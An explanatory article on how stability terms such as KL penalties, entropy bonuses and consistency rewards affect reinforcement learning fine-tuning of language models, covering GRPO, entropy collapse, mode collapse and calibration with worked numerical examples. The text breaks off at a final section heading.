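# Side effects of penalizing output variance or instability during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

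## What does it mean to penalize unstable output in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a person or program scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers often add terms to the training objective to keep the output stable. The most common term penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Others reward it for giving the same answer on repeated tries or when a user rewords the question. An entropy bonus instead encourages varied output.

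In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) give a commercial reason to want steady output, which is that a bank whose disclosures change with the phrasing of the question risks a compliance failure. But when a model gives three different answers to the same question, the disagreement is a sign that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Training that removes the disagreement may have supplied that knowledge or only hidden its absence. It is also hard to tell what caused the change, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even without a stability term, and the supervised training that usually comes first also affects the output.

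### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names two algorithms that dominate current practice, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well a response will do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt.

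A GRPO step starts with one prompt and a group of sampled responses, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*. A scorer gives each response a reward r. The algorithm then converts rewards into *advantages*:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the group has eight responses, six right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens in the right responses and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that begins with mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response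 for this reason. Finally, clipping limits the size of the step. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value under the policy that generated the response, the algorithm stops pushing it further in the same direction.

The group statistics, including the standard deviation, put the rewards on a common scale. Nothing in the formula above rewards responses for resembling each other, although Prabhune and colleagues write that GRPO's grouped form "directly encodes variance minimization". If only one response in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, much larger than the +0.58 each right response receives when six are right. Any pressure toward sameness has to come from the reward, the data, or an added term.

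Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to score the preferred response higher, and that model's score becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its tasks were mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check were followed.

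### Four things called instability

"Instability" can refer to at least four measurable quantities, and a penalty term that stabilizes one may not affect the others. To see the difference, suppose that on some class of questions a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Each answer is a single token.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At one position it is

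H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example it is 0.80 nats, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely answers. Training logs average it over all positions in a text, where many tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, so the logged values can be much smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, records a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Researchers call a fall toward zero *entropy collapse*.

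Developers can act on entropy directly by adding the term α·H to the objective, where H is entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested both signs of α in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. A positive α is the usual entropy bonus and raises entropy, while a negative α lowers it, which makes it the most literal penalty on output variance. Developers don't normally train with a negative α, but Jin and colleagues used −0.001 to study what happens when entropy collapse gets worse.

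Disagreement between samples concerns whole answers. *Sampled agreement* is how often repeated samples for one prompt give the same answer, and for two samples it equals the sum of the squared probabilities. In the example that is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%. Agreement and token entropy can come apart: a model that words one answer in a hundred ways has high token entropy and perfect agreement. To raise agreement, a developer can reward it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, draw 64 responses to a question, take the most common final answer, and score each response by

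R = 1 if its answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

This lowers variance between samples. The formula doesn't use an answer key, so answer A in the example earns the reward whether or not it is correct.

Drift from the reference model is a matter of distance between two distributions. The *reference model* is a fixed earlier model, usually the one that supervised training produced. The standard distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

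KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of log [ policy(y) / reference(y) ], over responses y drawn from the policy

The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model have identical distributions, and it grows when the policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Training maximizes reward − β·KL. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and *Tulu 3* tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 in most of its experiments.

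Two papers that report a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04 may have penalized divergence differently, because the effect of β depends on the implementation. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so implementations estimate the divergence from samples. PPO-based RLHF subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which the optimizer differentiates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators in both positions. Of the four combinations, only the plain log-ratio in the reward gave a gradient that on average equals the gradient of the intended penalty. GRPO's usual combination did not, although it trained without trouble.

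A KL penalty can raise or lower variance, because it pulls the policy's spread toward that of the reference model. It keeps variance higher than it would otherwise be when the rewards favor one answer and the reference model is broad, but it helps keep the policy narrow when the reference model is already narrow. Papers that omit the penalty describe its effect differently. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it "to encourage exploration", which implies that the penalty reduces variety. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that the penalty preserves entropy, but still omits it because its effect on reasoning tasks is "often negligible or counterproductive".

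A model's answers can still change when a prompt is reworded, even at temperature zero, which removes randomness from sampling. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) isolates this instability by writing k paraphrases of a question and answering each with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The score is the share of paraphrases that yield the most common answer, so if three of five give the same answer, the score is 0.6.

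Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, attack it with a reward. Their prompts come in pairs, one plain and one with a *cue*, meaning text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. For each response to the cued prompt the reward is

r = −(p_cue − p_plain) × (T − p_cue),

where p_cue and p_plain are the shares of responses that pick the suggested answer under each prompt, and T is 1 if this particular response picks it and 0 if not. They describe a model that picks the suggested answer in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without. A response that follows the cue then earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not earns +0.14. The pressure stops when the two rates match. So the term lowers variance between prompts and does not aim at variance within one. If the plain rate were 50% and the cued rate 90%,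 the same formula would make the answers to the cued prompt more varied.

Stability terms hold different things steady, depending on what their designers measure. The stability reward of Prabhune and colleagues is one minus a scaled gap between the entropies of two replies, for instance the replies to a man and to a woman who ask the same question about jobs. They compute entropy from the mix of symbols in the finished text, not from the policy's probabilities, so two replies that recommend opposite careers could count as perfectly stable. Other forms of *consistency training*, which *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) defines as optimizing a model "to have similar activations or outputs across situations", fine-tune the model on its own answers to clean prompts. This is supervised training, so its side effects are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

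### Penalties on other variances

Engineers also call a training run unstable when its reward curve jumps or crashes. Shah and colleagues use "training instabilities" in this sense. This kind of instability has no fixed relation to how varied a model's answers are. In *What Broke & Why*, for example, entropy fell steadily.

Several recent methods penalize the variance of something other than the model's answers, so none of these penalties rewards a model for repeating an answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely different scores for a single response about who created Superman. Their method multiplies the KL term by the variance of the scores, so that the policy moves less where the reward models disagree. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Variance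 Regularized Policy Optimization*, replace clipping with a penalty λ(ρ − 1)², where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. They prove that for small updates the KL divergence between the new and old policies is about half the variance of ρ. The penalty restrains the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, score each response on as many as 17 criteria. Their objective is approximately the mean score minus k/2 times the variance across criteria, which stops a high score for correctness from hiding a failure on safety.

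### Calibration, and a model that sharpens without learning

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. To measure the mismatch they use *expected calibration error*, which they credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The method sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

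ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean that the model is good at the task. For a language model, "confidence" may refer to the probability of an answer, the share of samples that agree on it, or a figure in the model's written output, and the three can differ.

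In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, suppose the model's top answer, A, is right on 70% of the questions. The model's confidence in A is 0.70, so its calibration error on these questions is zero. Suppose training then sharpens the probabilities to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, but the model learns nothing and A is still right 70% of the time. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.15 nats, while calibration error rises to 0.27 because confidence now exceeds accuracy by that amount. Two samples agree 94% of the time instead of 54%, so someone who asks twice to check for doubt now sees a conflict in about one of 17 tries instead of nearly half.

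Some benchmark scores still improve. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose A is the right answer on 70% of the questions, B on 20% and C on 10%. Pass@1 then rises from 0.54 to 0.68, because the model samples the less likely answers less often. Pass@10 falls from 0.94 to 0.75, because B and C rarely appear. A user who draws many samples and takes the most common answer is right 70% of the time before and after.

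If a checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, the rise in pass@1 raises the reward by 0.14 per question, even with no stability term in the objective. A KL penalty would offset little of this gain, because the sharpened distribution is 0.25 nats from the original, which subtracts only 0.01 at β = 0.04. A majority-vote reward also favors sharpening, since the share of samples that match A rises from 0.70 to 0.97. Maximizing the checker's reward and rewarding agreement can therefore produce the same three probabilities. To tell which of them caused the change, an experimenter has to train the model both with and without the stability term.

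## Why does reinforcement learning narrow a model's outputs even without such a penalty?

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that policy entropy fell to near zero in all of their many training runs without a stability term. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems that can be checked automatically. Base models come straight from pretraining, so earlier supervised fine-tuning can't explain the fall. They also set the KL coefficient to zero and added no entropy bonus.

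Most of the change came early. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added very little. Cui and colleagues found that one curve described the relation between accuracy R and entropy H in every run:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but they did not change when the researchers replaced GRPO with two other algorithms. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The curve also implies that accuracy cannot rise above b − a, because the exponential equals 1 at H = 0. Since exp(H) is roughly 1 + H near zero, a model whose entropy has dropped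 to 0.05 has only about 0.05a left to gain.

The fit doesn't establish that models gain reward by giving up entropy, as Cui and colleagues describe it. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and two such quantities will often lie on a smooth curve even if one doesn't cause the other. Cui and colleagues themselves doubt that the law is universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data that the policy had not generated. Jin and colleagues tested the relationship more directly, using an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run. The correlations they found between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to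 +0.63 on an instruction-following test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at two model sizes, and the final accuracy rankings did not follow the entropy rankings either. So a fall in entropy usually accompanies improvement under plain reward maximization, but a model can improve without it.

### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues, adapting a derivation by Liu (2025), explain the fall with a short calculation. For each possible next token v the model computes a raw score z(v), called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

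p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z)

Suppose one training update changes each logit by a small amount δ(v). The probabilities still have to sum to one, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. To first order, log p(v) changes by δ(v) − δ̄, where δ̄ is the mean of δ weighted by the probabilities. Putting this change into the formula for entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v) · (δ(v) − δ̄) · log p(v) = −Cov(log p, δ).

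Entropy therefore falls when the logits that rise belong to tokens that were already likely. The next step is to find which logits rise. Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, move each logit in proportion to its effect on expected reward. That effect is p(v)·A(v), where A(v) is the token's advantage. The factor p(v) is there because the model learns about a token only when it samples that token. With a learning rate η, δ(v) = η·p(v)·A(v), and so

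ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p·A).

In the earlier example, where answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the covariance can be positive or negative. If only A is right, the mean reward is 0.70 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The covariance is +0.099, so entropy falls. If only C is right, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9. The covariance is −0.032, so entropy rises. The rise is temporary, because the covariance turns positive once C becomes the most likely answer.

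Whether entropy falls thus depends on how often the model's most probable tokens are also the good ones, and in pretrained models they usually are. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that has no clipping and measured the covariance, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve had a similar shape to that of entropy loss. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest. At the first step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates on these high-covariance tokens.

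The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately. In a real network the logits share weights, so an update meant for one response also shifts others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies models trained as agents, shows that under certain conditions on the gradients, the penalties for bad responses lower the probability of every sampled response, including good ones. It also proves that entropy rises whenever the covariance is negative, so Cui and colleagues' rule doesn't imply that entropy falls in every kind of training.

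Jin and colleagues tested which updates narrow a model's outputs by leaving some tokens out of the training updates. Their model's entropy was about 0.37 before training and 0.018 after ordinary GRPO. It fell to 0.015 when they left out every token with a negative advantage, and rose to 0.88 when they left out every token with a positive advantage. A sampled token is usually a likely one, so rewarding it concentrates probability further, while punishing it spreads probability over tokens that the model did not sample.

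Clipping adds to the narrowing because it limits how much rare good tokens can gain in probability but doesn't restrict common ones. With a limit of 20%, a good token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.90 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. Jin and colleagues recorded an entropy of 0.067 without clipping and 0.54 with the upper limit raised to 28%. The entropy without clipping is still far below 0.37, so clipping explains only part of the fall.

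### Does maximizing accuracy require a single answer?

Some loss of entropy comes from the model getting better. When only one response is right, moving probability to it from wrong ones lowers entropy. The loss is a problem when several responses are right and the model keeps only one, which is called mode collapse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that maximizing accuracy makes mode collapse unavoidable. According to their Proposition 4.1, without an entropy term "any optimal solution" puts probability 1 on a single trajectory, meaning one complete response. They offer this as part of an explanation for overconfidence in trained models.

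The proof by Ma and colleagues uses linear programming. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, so it is a linear function of the distribution. The possible distributions form a simplex, which for three responses is a triangle. Each corner puts all the probability on one response. By a standard theorem, a linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at some corner. Ma and colleagues conclude from this that the optimum is a single response.

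The theorem shows only that one of the optima is a corner. If two corners tie, every point on the edge between them scores the same. Suppose A and B are two working programs for the same task. A policy that always writes A has an accuracy of 1, and so does one that writes each program half the time. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses is a global maximum of the RLVR objective, which contradicts the proposition.

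Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards in general, the proposition holds when one response scores strictly higher than all others. In RLHF, the reward model gives graded scores and will rarely give two different responses the same score, so maximizing its score with no other term in the objective favors a single response, even if the runner-up is nearly as good. A checker that only marks responses right or wrong, by contrast, gives all correct responses the same score.

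Dymetman also gives a standard for measuring collapse, the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with all wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. If A and B are right in the running example, the filtered model gives them 0.78 and 0.22, and its entropy is 0.53 nats, down from 0.80. Among fully correct distributions, it has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. A policy that is equally accurate but has less entropy has lost more variety than accuracy required. The reward does not steer training toward or away from the filtered model, so the outcome depends on how the updates move the policy.

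### How the more common answer wins

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the updates in a deliberately simple setting. A policy picks one outcome from a list, receives that outcome's reward, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. Each logit then changes at the rate p·a, where a is the advantage, just as in the derivation of Cui and colleagues. Subtracting one logit's rate from another's gives the result for any two outcomes i and j:

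d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

If two outcomes are both correct, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a·(p_i − p_j). As long as a is positive, the more probable outcome's lead grows. In the example, the model produces A 70% of the time and B 20%, so it is correct 90% of the time and each has an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The log-ratio of A to B therefore grows at a rate of 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05. A and B receive the same reward, but A gets larger updates because it is more probable, and those updates increase its lead.

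Sinha and colleagues conclude that the leader's share grows exponentially relative to the others and that collapse is inevitable. The process is slower with a checker's rewards, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the probability of a wrong one, which shrinks as the policy improves. Solving the equation for the example shows that the ratio of A to B rises from 3.5 to about 9 as the probability of the wrong answer C falls from 10% to 1%. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.38 nats, already below the filtered model's 0.53. The policy has therefore lost variety it could have kept, although B has not vanished. The ratio keeps growing after that, but more and more slowly.

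The claim that collapse occurs whatever the optimization algorithm or regularization is also too strong. Cui and colleagues give the logit change under natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each step, as η·A, without the factor p. Two outcomes with equal rewards therefore keep their ratio. The abstract's statement that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in *reward* fits this method but not the theorem. Cui and colleagues add that developers rarely use the method on language models because it takes too much computation. An entropy bonus, which is a form of regularization, adds another term to the equation. Lochab and colleagues prove that with a small enough bonus, the unique optimum is an even split among the correct responses.

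Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their simplified setting, policy gradient methods with no KL penalty converge to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, which for right-or-wrong rewards would be the filtered model. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use without a penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did and damaged its other skills less. But they did not measure whether equally good answers kept their relative probabilities, and a model can stay fairly close to its starting point and still lose some of those answers. In the example, the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.11 nats for the filtered model, 0.36 for a policy that always gives A, which was already the favorite, and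 1.61 for one that always gives B.

Real training also samples only a few responses per prompt, which puts rare answers at a further disadvantage. Lochab and colleagues point out that an answer whose probability is far below one over the group size seldom appears in a group. With eight responses per prompt, a correct answer with a 1% probability appears in about 8% of groups. In the other groups it receives no reward, and it loses probability when the correct answers that did appear gain. The researchers demonstrated this with a toy policy that had three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Even when the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO settled on one of them at random.

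Lochab and colleagues then tested the mechanism on language models, again without a KL penalty, by changing how GRPO divides credit among correct responses. Their method gives more credit to the less likely ones and leaves the total unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same (34.1% with GRPO, 33.9% with their method), while pass@64 rose from 68.4% to 73.2%. This gain suggests that GRPO's uneven credit had been suppressing some correct answers. On the two DeepSeek models they tested, pass@64 also rose by more than three points, though pass@1 fell by two points on the smaller one.

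### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, removes the factor p from the update by dividing each response's reward by the probability of its outcome. The algorithm estimates that probability as the outcome's share of the group. Suppose that five of eight responses give A, one gives B and two give C, with A and B correct. Each A response gets a reward of 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6 and the single B response gets 8, so the two outcomes receive the same total. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of 2 from each reward. Because the A responses are slightly below that mean, the update makes them less likely even though they are correct.

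In the idealized setting, each logit changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i · Σ r,

where the sum runs over the rewards of all outcomes. The change stops when p_i = r_i / Σ r, that is, when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this point from any start. With A and B correct and C wrong, that means 50%, 50% and 0%. For right-or-wrong rewards this is a sensible target. It is less attractive for graded ones: if one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best outcome ends up with a probability of only 9%.

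Sinha and colleagues tried the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some experimental data. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised the share of valid answers found by repeated sampling from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. Both arms of the comparison included a KL penalty, so the gains show what the scaling adds to such a penalty, not how far a model collapses without one.

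A smaller experiment isolates the effect of popularity. A policy moves through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to the first and only 7 to the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually chose the first nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. With the scaled reward, the policy kept reaching both end points, though it settled on a few of the paths to each.

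The method depends on good estimates of how common each outcome is, and small groups give poor estimates. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% as the researchers varied the group size and the cap on the scaling, with no steady trend. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same outcome. This is easy for a graph or a final number, but harder for essays, which can make the same point in entirely different sentences.

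## Does a KL penalty preserve diversity or destroy it?

A KL penalty preserves some of the variety that plain reward maximization loses, but it can't add variety that the reference model lacks. When good responses earn slightly different rewards, a weak penalty barely protects the lower-scoring ones. Some researchers have proved that the penalty rules out mode collapse, while others have proved that it makes collapse part of the objective, though both start from the same formula for the optimal policy.

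### The policy that maximizes the objective

For one prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of writing response y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The objective is

J = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log [π(y) / ref(y)].

The second sum is KL(policy ‖ reference), which researchers call the *reverse* KL. To find the policy that maximizes J, define a target distribution

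G(y) = ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β·[log G(y) − log ref(y) + log Z]. With this in place of R(y), the reference terms in J cancel and leave

J = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ G).

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the divergence from G is zero. The best policy is therefore G itself, which is the reference model with every probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

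Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence, and G as the posterior. They argued that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a "degenerate distribution", and that RLHF models stay fluent and varied because the penalty prevents this. They added that the whole distribution matters even when a user needs only one answer, because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty.

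GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drew a much less favorable conclusion from the same formula. They compared the target probabilities of two responses, which removes Z:

log [G(y₁) / G(y₂)] = log [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

The diversity of the target distribution depends on how much the responses' probabilities differ under the reference model and on how large their reward gap is relative to β.

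### What the target looks like

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two responses and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better-scoring response is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely under the target. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is e^2.5, or about 12. The ratio depends only on the reward gap divided by β, so a coefficient that is strong for rewards between 0 and 1 is weak for rewards between 0 and 10.

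This case matters most for RLHF, where a reward model assigns graded scores. Banerjee and colleagues found that identically trained reward models can give the same response very different scores, so a gap of 0.1 between two good essays may be noise. With a weak KL penalty, the policy would still put nearly all its probability on the higher-scoring one.

If two responses earn the same reward, the last term vanishes and their probability ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. In the running example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If A and B are correct, the target at β = 0.04 gives A 0.78 and B 0.22, while C falls to about one in 650 billion. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. A is 3.5 times as likely as B in both cases. Changing β therefore changes how much probability remains on wrong answers, but not the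 relative probabilities of the correct ones.

When β is small, this target is nearly the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong responses removed. The reward alone doesn't favor any split between A and B, but training without a penalty widens A's lead. With the penalty, the best split matches the reference model's proportions.

Those proportions can be very uneven. The probability of a long response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of 100 tokens in one proof is 10% less likely than its counterpart in another, the whole proof is about 38,000 times less likely. GX-Chen and colleagues consider such a target collapsed because in practice it leaves out a correct answer. They add that lowering β does not restore the rare proof. If developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy, the penalty preserves whatever imbalance training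 has produced by then.

**Different rewards and different reference probabilities.** Here β decides which response wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the target when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132.

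At β = 0.15, the familiar response is 1.3 times as likely as the better one under the target. At β = 0.10, the better one is 1.8 times as likely as the familiar one, and at β = 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely. Their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. A developer who wanted both responses would have to find that range, which differs for every pair of responses.

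### Proofs that the penalty prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on both. In an appendix, they derive the same target and note that exp(R/β) is always positive. Every response with a positive probability under the reference model therefore also has one under the target, a property called full support. They infer that the model writing the errors "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

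The proof is correct, but full support is a weak guarantee. In the case with the e^100 ratio, the less likely response has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, which is positive but too small for anyone ever to sample it. A language model also computes its probabilities with exponentials, so it gives every token a positive probability even after training without a penalty has driven its entropy almost to zero. Juneja and colleagues note that the target concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the coefficient shrinks, which GX-Chen and colleagues call collapse.

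Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a more informative theorem. They study a small transformer that has to write a path from one node of a network to another. For a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, they prove that wherever training with a KL penalty comes to rest, each possible next node k either has zero probability or satisfies

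q(k) ∝ q_base(k)·exp(p(k)/λ).

Here q_base is the probability before reinforcement learning, p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out valid, and λ corresponds to β. The penalty stops a valid but unusual node from becoming arbitrarily rare, but also from becoming very common, which is a drawback if the base model gave it too little probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is "reasonably capable", but lowers training accuracy.

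The experiments used a one-layer model and a network of 100 nodes, and measured diversity as the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but eventually wrote only one path for each. Stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. On new pairs, the penalty reduced the damage from training too long but limited how far accuracy could rise.

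The condition about the base model is Wang and colleagues' interpretation, not a premise of the theorem. For right-or-wrong rewards, the formula for G makes this condition more precise. If the reference model answers correctly with probability a, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer, a/(1 − a), by exp(1/β). Correct answers get less than half of the probability only if a is below roughly exp(−1/β), which is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one in 72 billion at β = 0.04. So at these strengths the penalty barely reduces accuracy at the optimum on tasks that the model can sometimes do. Even without the penalty, the model usually wouldn't learn answers much rarer than that, because they almost never appear in a group of samples.

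### Would the opposite divergence do better?

A common proposal is to replace the reverse KL with the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), which averages over responses drawn from the reference model. The forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of these responses approaches zero, whereas the reverse KL adds no direct penalty for a response the policy has stopped writing. Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both.

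Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, use the distinction between forward and reverse KL to explain collapse under GRPO. They show that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus of strength α is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to a distribution proportional to exp(R/α). They treat GRPO as the limit where α goes to zero and attribute the collapse to the reverse KL being mode-seeking. But by their own derivation, the target in that limit puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, so a policy that matched it perfectly would be just as narrow under the forward KL.

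GX-Chen and colleagues make this objection in general form. The bell curve has to choose between peaks because it has only one. A language model can represent many peaks, and if it can match the target exactly, both divergences reach their minimum at the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, moreover, the divergence in the penalty measures the distance to the reference model, so changing it changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

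G_fwd(y) = β·ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. They also prove that, in general, the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition doesn't carry over automatically.

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, as the reverse KL does. In the running example at β = 0.04, A is still 3.5 times as likely as B. The main difference is that the wrong answer C keeps a probability of 0.4%, compared with one in 650 billion under the reverse KL.

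When rewards are unequal, the choice between forward and reverse KL matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that coverage depends "primarily" on other factors. Suppose there are only two responses, each with a reference probability of one half, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the forward KL target makes the better response about 200 times as likely as the other, compared with about 10^43 times under reverse KL. The worse response then has a probability of about 0.5% under forward KL, so it will appear about once in every 200 samples.

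### When the code penalizes something else

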